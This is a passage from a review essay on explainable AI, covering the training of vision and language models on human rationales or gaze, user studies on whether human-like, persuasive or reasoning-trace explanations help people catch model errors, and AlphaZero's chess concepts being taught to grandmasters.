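The second term pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. With this term applied to only 1 per cent of the training data, the model still reached 48.9 per cent, more than HINT with human maps.

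The human maps did have some effect on which regions the networks relied on. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three that people had found most relevant. HINT and SCR did better on this measure with human cues than with the others, but only 29.76 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 19.78 per cent of SCR's met it. As with the umbrellas and the wet road, some of the answers that failed may have rested on good evidence that people hadn't marked. The networks' grounds would then be better than these figures suggest, but the gain in accuracy still couldn't be attributed to the human maps, since random maps raised accuracy just as much.

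In one contrary result, accuracy on VQAv2 improved slightly when Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned on all the VQAv2 training questions rather than only those with human cues. They regard training on human grounds as a good aim that these experiments failed to test properly, and recommend reporting accuracy on both training and test questions.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, trace part of the problem to the test. If a test requires a network to use the relevant object in the image, the network should give almost no correct answers without proper grounding. On VQA-CPv2, however, UpDn answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly with bad grounding and 14 per cent correctly with good grounding. On such a test, a network's score and its grounding can each improve without the other.

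They built a stricter test by keeping the question and changing the object it asks about. If the answer was "cat", the picture might now have a dog or a bird in the same place. They edited the list of objects and attributes that represents each picture, rather than the photograph itself. UpDn's accuracy was only 16 per cent, and it answered correctly with bad grounding on fewer than 4 per cent of the questions.

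Reich and Schultz then corrected the picture descriptions in the training data so that they always included the object the question was about, and retrained UpDn. Accuracy on the stricter test rose to 64 per cent, and the share of questions with good grounding rose from 27 to 66 per cent. They had not changed how often each answer occurred in training, so a new set of memorised answers can't explain the improvement. The result also suggests why map penalties may achieve so little, since making a network rely on the region with the cat does little good if the description it receives of that region doesn't mention a cat.

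### Better evidence from photographs and gaze

The neural harmonizer raised a vision transformer's resemblance to the human maps from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, far above the previous best of 38, and improved the transformer's accuracy by 4 per cent. Fel and colleagues also retrained three other networks. Two showed similar improvements, while the third became much more human-like but hardly more accurate.

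The main paper describes no control with random or shuffled maps, so part of the gain in accuracy could have come from regularization. Fel and colleagues did check that two of the networks only matched their published accuracy when trained on the same schedule without human maps, but they mention no such check for the vision transformer. Still, the explanation that fits HINT doesn't easily apply here, because ImageNet doesn't reverse the usual answers between training and testing. On VQAv2, which doesn't reverse them either, HINT mostly lowered accuracy.

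The rise in resemblance is harder to dismiss. Training on noise can't teach a network where people will mark a new photograph. Favouring the centre wouldn't be enough to produce the rise either, since the average human map had outscored only half of the original networks. The retrained networks also came closer to people in the experiment with partly hidden animals, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. That experiment measures decisions, so the result suggests that the training changed how the networks used the picture.

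More recent work uses eye movements. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, trained five models to describe what a person wearing a camera is doing, or will do in the next two seconds. About 33 hours of video came with recordings of where the wearer was looking. The penalty compares the share of attention A that the model gives each cell of the picture with the share of gaze H:

D(A‖H) = Σ A log(A/H)

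The training penalty is largest when the model attends to places where the person wearing the camera didn't look. The models need no gaze data after training. Pani and Yang scored each description from 0 to 1 for how closely its meaning matched a reference text. Scores rose by 0.089 to 0.105 for predictions of the next action, depending on the model, and by 0.049 to 0.069 for descriptions of the current action.

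Pani and Yang ran several controls on one of the models, whose prediction score had risen from 0.653 to 0.751. With the extra attention layers but no gaze penalty, it scored 0.632 and 0.670 in two comparisons, so the new layers account for little of the gain. A penalty based on a single gaze point per frame gave 0.651, no better than the original model. The score improved only when they combined the gaze points from a fifth of a second into a broader map. They report no training on random or shuffled gaze, which would have shown whether a broad map in the wrong place works as well.

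The wearer's gaze is an unusual kind of human ground because people usually look at an object just before they reach for it, so the gaze contains information about the action that the model has to predict. A gain from using gaze may mean only that gaze is a good clue to behaviour, not that models generally do better when they share people's reasons.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applied a similar penalty to models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Very few robot datasets include eye tracking, so the gaze maps came mostly from another network that predicts where people would look. The success rate rose from 85.9 to 95.5 per cent on ten simulated tasks that involve finding a bowl and putting it on a plate, and the average over four sets of tasks rose from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent.

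Here the controls come closer to what is needed. With uniform maps, which give every cell the same weight, the success rate on the ten bowl tasks fell to 57.1 per cent. Pani and Yang conclude that only structured gaze helps. But a uniform target forces the model to spread its attention over the whole scene, which could itself harm performance, whereas a shuffled map would keep the attention concentrated and only move it. A more informative comparison used maps from DeepGaze, a different predictor that takes single frames as input instead of short clips. These maps also have structure, yet the success rate was 86.3 per cent, almost the same as with no gaze. That result is hard to explain if any concentrated map improves performance.

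However, two of the ten tasks account for more than four-fifths of the gain. In one of them, picking up a bowl next to a plate, success rose from 50 to 100 per cent, but even the uniform maps raised it to 70.7 per cent. In two other tasks, the gaze-trained model did worse than the original. When it failed to take a bowl out of a drawer, its attention was on the cabinet handle.

The best results also came from a very weak penalty. The average success rate was 90.8 per cent with λ at 0.001, 82.2 per cent with λ at 0.01 and 41.6 per cent with λ at 10. Human gaze was useful as a suggestion about where to look, but forcing the model to follow it closely made the robot perform much worse.

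### Training on people's reasons in text

For text, designers can train a model on the words that people highlighted. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, give the model those words on their own, together with random selections from the same text. If g is the model's score for the correct label, the added loss is

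−log( exp g(human words) / Σ exp g(selection) )

where the sum covers the human words and the random selections. Suppose a favourable film review scores 2 for "great movie" and 1 and 0 for two random selections. The fraction is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and the loss is about 0.41. It falls as the human words come to support the label more strongly than the random ones do. The random words are part of the method here, so they don't serve as a control like the random maps in HINT.

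Resck and colleagues varied the weight of this loss and measured how well explanations from LIME matched the human highlights. On a hate speech dataset, one small language model gained 1.1 points of resemblance and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simpler model based on word counts gained 7.0 points of resemblance but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. In the other seven combinations of model and dataset, resemblance rose by between 0.4 and 2.5 points, and accuracy changed by less than a point. They picked these models by hand from the test results, which probably makes the figures look better than they should.

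The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Sufficiency usually rose, by as much as 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually fell, by at most 0.10. The rise in sufficiency is weaker evidence than it looks, because these models were trained on the same kind of fragment that the test uses and may only have become used to short inputs.

People can also write out their reasons, and a model can learn to write similar ones. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations closer to human ones are more useful to a second model choosing the answer. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on explanations people wrote for five-option questions about everyday knowledge. One version learned only to write explanations, while the other also learned to judge whether an answer was right.

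| Source of the explanation | Similarity to human explanations | Rated as valid reasoning | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| Model that only explains | 0.311 | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| Model that explains and answers | 0.250 | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| People | – | 49.0% | 94.5% |

The explanations closer to human ones were no more useful, although raters judged them valid almost three times as often. Kunz and colleagues suggest that even nonsensical explanations can supply helpful associations. For example, one question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and the models had to explain why "painful memories" was wrong. The more human-like model wrote that painful memories are not a feeling. The other wrote that someone "in fear of being embarrassed" is called a bad person. This makes no sense as a reason, but it introduces words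 that may point towards a better answer.

The second model did extremely well with the explanations that people wrote, perhaps because they sometimes reveal the answer. Some contain little more than a statement that an option is incorrect. On a second dataset, about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, explanations from the two sources were almost equally human-like, and both made the second model slightly less accurate than it was with no explanation. The models were small and often wrote badly, so current ones might give different results. The study also measured how useful explanations were to a classifier, which doesn't show how useful they would be to a person.

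### Human grounds or human-looking explanations

Resck and colleagues argue that their method escapes Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to explanations designed to persuade. They use the human highlights to train the model and leave LIME unchanged. If LIME's explanations then look more human, the most likely reason is that the model relies more on the words that people chose.

This defence does not apply to every method in this section. HINT, SCR, the neural harmonizer and the gaze penalties all put the explanation into the loss, so a network can reduce the penalty by changing its map without changing its grounds. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation networks show that this is possible for attention. A penalty on gradients may also have little to correct if the network can recognise rain from either the umbrellas or the wet road, because its sensitivity to each may then be close to zero.

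A better match between the maps therefore can't show that training has changed a model's grounds. To show that, someone has to change the input and check the model's decisions, as in the experiment with partly hidden animals or the test that swaps a cat for a dog.

The bank could run the same kind of test. It might retrain its model with a penalty for relying on anything that underwriters don't cite, or keep the model as it is and train a language model on old refusal letters to write the explanations. Either way, the applicant would read that her income is unstable. If the retraining worked, giving her file a steady salary would lower her score sharply, and changing ordinary account details would hardly affect it. If the bank had changed only the letters, the account details would still decide her score, and she would have even less chance of finding out.

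## Experiments with users: do human-like explanations help people judge a model's answers?

Several experiments have tested whether human-like explanations help people judge a model's answers, as a loan officer must when using the file and the explanation to decide which of the bank's refusals to let stand. In most of these experiments, people found the explanations convincing but did not get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

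### Human and machine highlights compared

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human and machine explanations in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. Their questions came from SQuAD, a public dataset in which the answer to each question appears in a short passage. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer was "Khagan", but BERT, an early language model, answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Each participant saw the passage, the model's answer and some highlighted words, and had to decide whether the model was right.

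To collect human explanations, Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to answer questions of this kind and support their answers, either by highlighting words or by writing an explanation. This produced 74 sets of highlights and 82 written explanations. Of the written explanations, 60 just copied, paraphrased or pointed to part of the passage, and only six clarified something or said why another answer was wrong.

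The machine highlights came from two methods that give each word a share of the credit for the model's output. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes in steps from a blank text to the real one. The other method was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Both sets of highlights overlapped with the human highlights by less than a quarter. Pafla and colleagues displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had marked, hoping to make the machine highlights look more human.

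Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Each person saw one type of explanation or none. Everyone was told that an AI had produced all the answers and explanations, so a preference for human authors could not affect the ratings. The highlights and the written explanations went with different sets of questions, so their scores are not comparable.

| Questions | What participants saw | Correct judgements | Per cent |
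|---|---|---|---|
| Set for highlights | Human highlights | 92 of 128 | 71.9 |
| Set for highlights | Relevance propagation | 87 of 120 | 72.5 |
| Set for highlights | Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8 |
| Set for highlights | Highlight of the answer only | 86 of 120 | 71.7 |
| Set for highlights | No explanation | 95 of 120 | 79.2 |
| Set for written explanations | Written by people | 92 of 120 | 76.7 |
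| Set for written explanations | Written by ChatGPT | 81 of 120 | 67.5 |
| Set for written explanations | Extract from the passage | 81 of 120 | 67.5 |
| Set for written explanations | No explanation | 87 of 120 | 72.5 |

Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. Participants were most accurate with integrated gradients, the method they rated lowest, but they also took longer with it. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and people who saw no explanation did about as well as the most accurate group. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the less helpful highlights made people read the passage more carefully, but they did not test this.

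Highlighting only the answer was about as popular as the human highlights. Participants may therefore have valued being shown where to look in the passage more than another person's reasons.

With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. According to an analysis of earlier studies that Pafla and colleagues cite, adding explanations to an AI's advice changed performance by about 0.07 standard deviations. By the usual formula, reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 3,200 people per group. The human highlights also supported answers that people had given, while the machine highlights supported BERT's answers. A wrong answer in the human group was a person's honest mistake, which may have been harder to spot than one of BERT's.

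### When trust goes with worse judgement

Participants who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. Accuracy was also lower among those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). Across all groups, participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones.

Trusting the model made users less accurate partly because the model was wrong so often. If half the answers were wrong, a user who accepted every answer would be right 50 per cent of the time, but this would rise to 95 per cent if only 5 per cent were wrong. A user who accepted 85 per cent of the right answers and rejected 80 per cent of the wrong ones would be right 82.5 per cent of the time in the first case and about 85 per cent in the second. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that trust is harmful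 in general, and it might reverse with a more accurate model.

People who accept an AI's wrong answer have not always been misled by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, counting only people who first answer correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong answer. Pafla and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers first, so their 48 per cent includes people who would have misread the passage without the AI.

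Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge an explanation by whether it highlights the words they would have chosen, and call this *explanation confirmation bias*. When they tried out the machine highlights before the study, they noticed that they liked those that matched their own choices and felt frustrated by the rest. The experiment offers some indirect support, because participants rated human highlights as better than integrated gradients only when the answer was right. Readers who have found the right answer themselves probably expect much the same words to be highlighted.

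In the loan example, an officer who already suspects unstable income would find "unstable income" a good explanation before checking anything. She would become more confident in the refusal because the explanation resembles her own view, although she would learn nothing from it about the account details.

### What an explanation can teach, and to whom

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, approached the problem mathematically. They asked what a person could learn from an explanation if she used it perfectly. For a case x, let f(x) be the right answer and g(x) the model's answer. The model's error is

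z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Most explanation methods compute their explanation from the model g and the case alone. Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about such explanations:

1. If a person has not seen the model's answer, the explanation can help her predict it.
2. If she has seen the model's answer, the explanation cannot improve her knowledge of the right answer or of whether the model is wrong, unless she brings some knowledge of the task.

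The second theorem holds because the explanation depends only on the model and the case, so once these are fixed, it would be the same whatever the right answer was. The proof also assumes that the model's answer is the best guess it can make. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore can't do better than follow the model. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and sees that a model has filed a story under sport because of the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols leads the model to choose "sport", but not whether it should.

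The loan example shows what knowledge of the task adds. Suppose a model refuses 100 applicants, 80 of whom would have failed to repay. The explanation cites missed payments for 60 of the refusals, and the model is right about 57 of them. It cites the location of the branch for the other 40, and the model is right about 23.

One officer sees the explanations only as "feature A" and "feature B". She cannot tell that one of them is odd, so her best policy is to accept all 100 refusals, which makes her right 80 times. A colleague sees the real names and thinks the location of a branch is a poor reason to refuse anyone. She rereads the 40 files refused for that reason and decides 30 of them correctly. She accepts the other 60 refusals, of which 57 are correct, so she is right 87 times in total. Both officers received the same information about the model, and the seven extra correct decisions came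 from what the second officer knew about lending.

The theorem covers only whether a person can identify errors better herself, so it leaves out the practical benefit of knowing which decisions someone else should check. Suppose the first officer learned from past records that refusals based on feature B are right only 23 times out of 40. Accepting them would still be her best guess, since more than half are right, but she would now know which files to send for a second opinion. Chen and colleagues do recommend adding this kind of information to explanations, such as the model's past accuracy when it relied on a particular feature.

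Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve decisions on a specified task. One of their measures is the best performance that anyone could achieve with the explanation. On this approach, the same explanation may be useless to an officer who can only accept or refuse a file but useful to one who can also refer it to a colleague.

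Chen and colleagues describe two checks that a knowledgeable person can make. The first is whether the model used *relevant* information, and a model that predicts reoffending from race fails it. The second is whether the *mechanism* makes sense, meaning that the information affects the answer in the right way. A model fails this check if it treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

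Resemblance therefore has a more useful role than persuading people. An officer can make these checks only if she understands the explanation's terms, so it helps if the explanation takes a human-like form. But its content must be free to differ from what she would say herself. If every explanation had cited the grounds an underwriter would give, the second officer would never have discovered the 40 doubtful refusals.

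A user's knowledge can also mislead her. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The fake reviews in the dataset came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would dismiss the word as irrelevant, and so would reject a clue that worked, at least in this dataset. An explanation might instead be used to teach the user something new, rather than to check the model against what she already knows.

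### Same prediction, different reason

To test the importance of task knowledge, Chen and colleagues asked 242 participants to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An invented model gave a prediction for each case and named the feature that mattered more. The 106 participants who saw the features only as A and B agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real names.

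A narrower comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The model's prediction and reason both matched this view when it cited education for predicting that someone in their twenties with a master's degree would earn more than 50,000 dollars, or that an older person who had left school early would have a low income. These participants agreed with such predictions 91 per cent of the time when the model cited education, and 84 per cent of the time when it made the same predictions but cited age.

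Since the predictions were the same, the seven-point difference came from the reasons. That difference is small, considering that youth is an absurd reason to expect a high income. Most people seem to have accepted a prediction they would have made anyway, whatever reason was given. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it shows that human-like reasons make a prediction more acceptable, but not that they improve people's judgement.

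Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, adjusted the reasons to suit each person. Their 167 participants first made decisions without an AI, and the researchers inferred from these how much weight each person gave to each factor. In the main part of the experiment, each participant made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and then decided again. The explanation was a mixture of the model's weights and the participant's own:

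weight shown = (1 − α) × model's weight + α × participant's weight

At α = 0 the explanation showed the model's criteria, and at α = 1 it showed only the participant's. Suppose the bank's model gives a weight of 0.8 to account details and 0.2 to income, while an officer gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At α = 0.75 she would read that income had a weight of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.73, although the model's actual weight for it was 0.2. The prediction never changed, and participants did not know about the adjustment until afterwards.

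Participants made 50 decisions each, ten at each of five values of α. In two of the tasks, predicting someone's income and predicting whether someone would want a second date, they agreed with the AI more often when α was 0.75 or higher. For dating, the effect appeared even at 0.25. In a third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, the adjustment didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, but it did make them more satisfied with it and more trusting of it.

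This is stronger evidence about resemblance than the comparison of highlights, because each person saw explanations that matched her criteria to different degrees. The explanations became more persuasive as they became less faithful. The reoffending result is reassuring about the decisions people made, but Jacovi and Goldberg worried about this kind of added trust when judges use risk scores. That trust might affect later decisions, which the experiment did not measure.

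When Yang and colleagues revealed the adjustment, 71.8 per cent of participants objected to its use for predicting reoffending, and 95.2 per cent said that people should be told about it. Participants were more tolerant of it in the dating task but still broadly expected disclosure.

### Fluent narratives

Language models can turn almost any explanation into readable prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prose improves decisions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 predictions about either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

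Marusich and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, including one that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups. Participants followed the model's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. This tendency seemed to weaken when the explanation was extremely persuasive, perhaps because participants found it overdone.

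Following GPT-4o more often did not raise accuracy, although the model was right about 70 per cent of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

About 30 per cent of participants who saw only the model's prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23 per cent of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that explanations made people less discerning is therefore suggestive. There is firmer evidence that explanations did not clearly improve accuracy.

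A series of experiments with a similar purpose used language models instead of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 make 2,730 judgements. Narratives explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, and the models estimated the size of each forecast's error.

The judges were right 45.0 per cent of the time without a narrative, 47.9 per cent with the real narrative, and 45.8 per cent with an irrelevant one written about a different week. None of these differences was significant. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the irrelevant one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. But the increase was small, and for the irrelevant narratives it fell just short of significance.

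The most striking result came when Lukassen and colleagues gave the forecasting model false figures that showed too little consumption in cold weeks and too much in warm ones. The judges identified 30 per cent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15 per cent with them. The narratives accurately described how the model had used the false figures, so a faithful explanation can make a bad forecast look sensible. The narratives may partly have made the judges more willing to answer "reliable" in general, since accuracy on the sound forecasts was also slightly higher with narratives (98 per cent against 95).

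These results are a warning about language models that check other models' work, but they are weak evidence about people because, as Poché and colleagues warned, models that stand in for people may not rely on the explanations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the narratives they judged.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many recent language models produce a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, that often reads like a person working through the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such traces help people detect wrong answers. The problems were science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school and could follow an explanation, but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from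 DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. The last column of the table is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted, a simple measure of how well they told the two apart.

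| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces made people more trusting whether or not the answer was right. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw a trace accepted far more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. By the measure in the last column, traces did as well as arguments on both sides.

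People who saw arguments on both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when a mistake would be serious. But the evidence is weak because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. With samples that small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven percentage points between two groups, which is roughly how much better these people did than those who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues report no statistical tests of these comparisons in their main text.

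Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the arguments in favour of the answer but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces. They evidently mistook a good argument for an account of the model's reasoning, since the traces came from the model that produced the answer and the arguments came from a different model that had no part in it. Palod and colleagues stress that traces are not necessarily faithful, but a convincing argument written afterwards by another model is even weaker evidence of how the answer came about.

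Favourable ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and were right 56 per cent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and were right 67 per cent of the time. Answers were wrong more often when people found the trace unhelpful, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

Long traces are also hard to check. Users quoted in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace corrected itself or changed direction. To find mistakes, they searched the web or compared the steps with what they already knew. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument, since the users relied on information from outside the explanation.

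A generally suspicious person will reject many wrong answers without knowing what is wrong with them, so asking people to judge only the final answer doesn't show whether they found the mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter test using 42 reasoning traces, each with one planted error. Participants had to locate the faulty step and then identify the type of error.

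### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments have found that explanations improve judgement. In an early one, reported in *Human-centric justification of machine learning predictions* (2017), Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown generated explanations in ordinary language for people with no training in machine learning. The explanations helped users decide correctly whether a prediction was accurate, and users were also more satisfied with them. Because the explanations drew on knowledge of the subject as well as on the model, the theorem about explanations derived from the model alone does not rule out this benefit.

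Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, also found a gain in accuracy. Participants judged the fat content of food with help from an AI. Those who saw explanations of its recommendations gave 74 per cent correct answers, compared with 68 per cent for those who did not. They also trusted the AI more. Most people can recognise fatty ingredients, so the participants had some knowledge to apply to the explanations. However, the groups were very uneven, as 65 people saw explanations and only 19 saw recommendations alone.

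Orson Xu led a more demanding test of whether expertise matters, a study of an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). The participants were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing the diseases a picture might show (MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Participants saw the AI's prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

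DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, the written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the bare prediction or the similar images did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with a written explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone. Lay people often became more confident whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanations often cited skin features that were ambiguous or hard to see, which an untrained person could not easily dispute.

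Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with written explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did not make physicians right more often than the prediction alone did, and may have made the AI's help slightly less useful. But physicians who saw them had a better sense of when their own answers were right.

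That is a benefit even if accuracy doesn't improve. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 70 patients out of 100 correctly. One is 70 per cent confident about every patient, while the other is very confident about most of the 70 and doubtful about most of the 30. The second doctor can better tell which patients to refer to a specialist, so her patients will probably do better. An explanation helps the loan officer in the same way if it makes clearer which refusals to pass on.

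The lay people and the physicians had different tasks, so expertise may not account for the whole contrast between them. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed proposals for innovations. The results suggest that even experienced people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendations than when it only makes them. The success of an innovation is hard to predict, so the evaluators may have had little firm knowledge to help them challenge a plausible explanation.

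According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the results of the skin study suggest a precaution in which users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. At the bank, the officer would record her own decision on a file before she saw the score and the explanation. The bank could then count how often an explanation changed her mind, and how often it changed a right decision to a wrong one.

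## Explanations in terms that people did not have

Some models outperform every human expert, and the reasons behind their decisions may be worth learning even though no person would have given them. Chess is a good place to look for such reasons, because people have studied it for centuries and programs now play it far better than any human.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many familiar chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2023).

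AlphaZero's network describes each position by a long list of numbers, z, and the program searches through possible continuations before it settles on one. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred continuation at least as high as an inferior one at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If a description had only three numbers, it might be (2, 0, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 3, 1) for the other. The weights (1, 0, 0) would then give the preferred line a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues looked for lists with few non-zero weights, so that each would represent one idea without irrelevant detail.

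Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts in two stages, first for whether they could be taught and then for whether they were new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some positions illustrating it and tested that version on others. They chose a version that rarely picked the final version's move in such positions. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original set.

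The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Each player's puzzles covered three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

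| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

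AlphaZero's continuation is a reason for the move that no player had offered, but a strong player can check it by playing the moves through. Nobody could define what the puzzles for one concept have in common, though the grandmaster apparently learned to apply it. Schut and colleagues describe this concept only loosely, as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that the description may not capture it fully.

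The evidence that the grandmasters learned is encouraging but limited. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They describe no control group of grandmasters, although they had run a control for the AI student. They acknowledge that the players may only have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that players of this strength look for them anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to settle this.

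Evidence from Go is broader because it covers ordinary play rather than a few dozen puzzles. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that astonished commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues, who found that human players improved in the following years by breaking with traditional strategies. But a historical trend can't show how much of the improvement came from the program's ideas and how much from other changes in how players trained.

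*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes making this kind of teaching a central aim. It calls a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it communicates what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's own performance. By this test, an explanation need not resemble anything people would have given, as long as they can use it.

### New words for machine concepts

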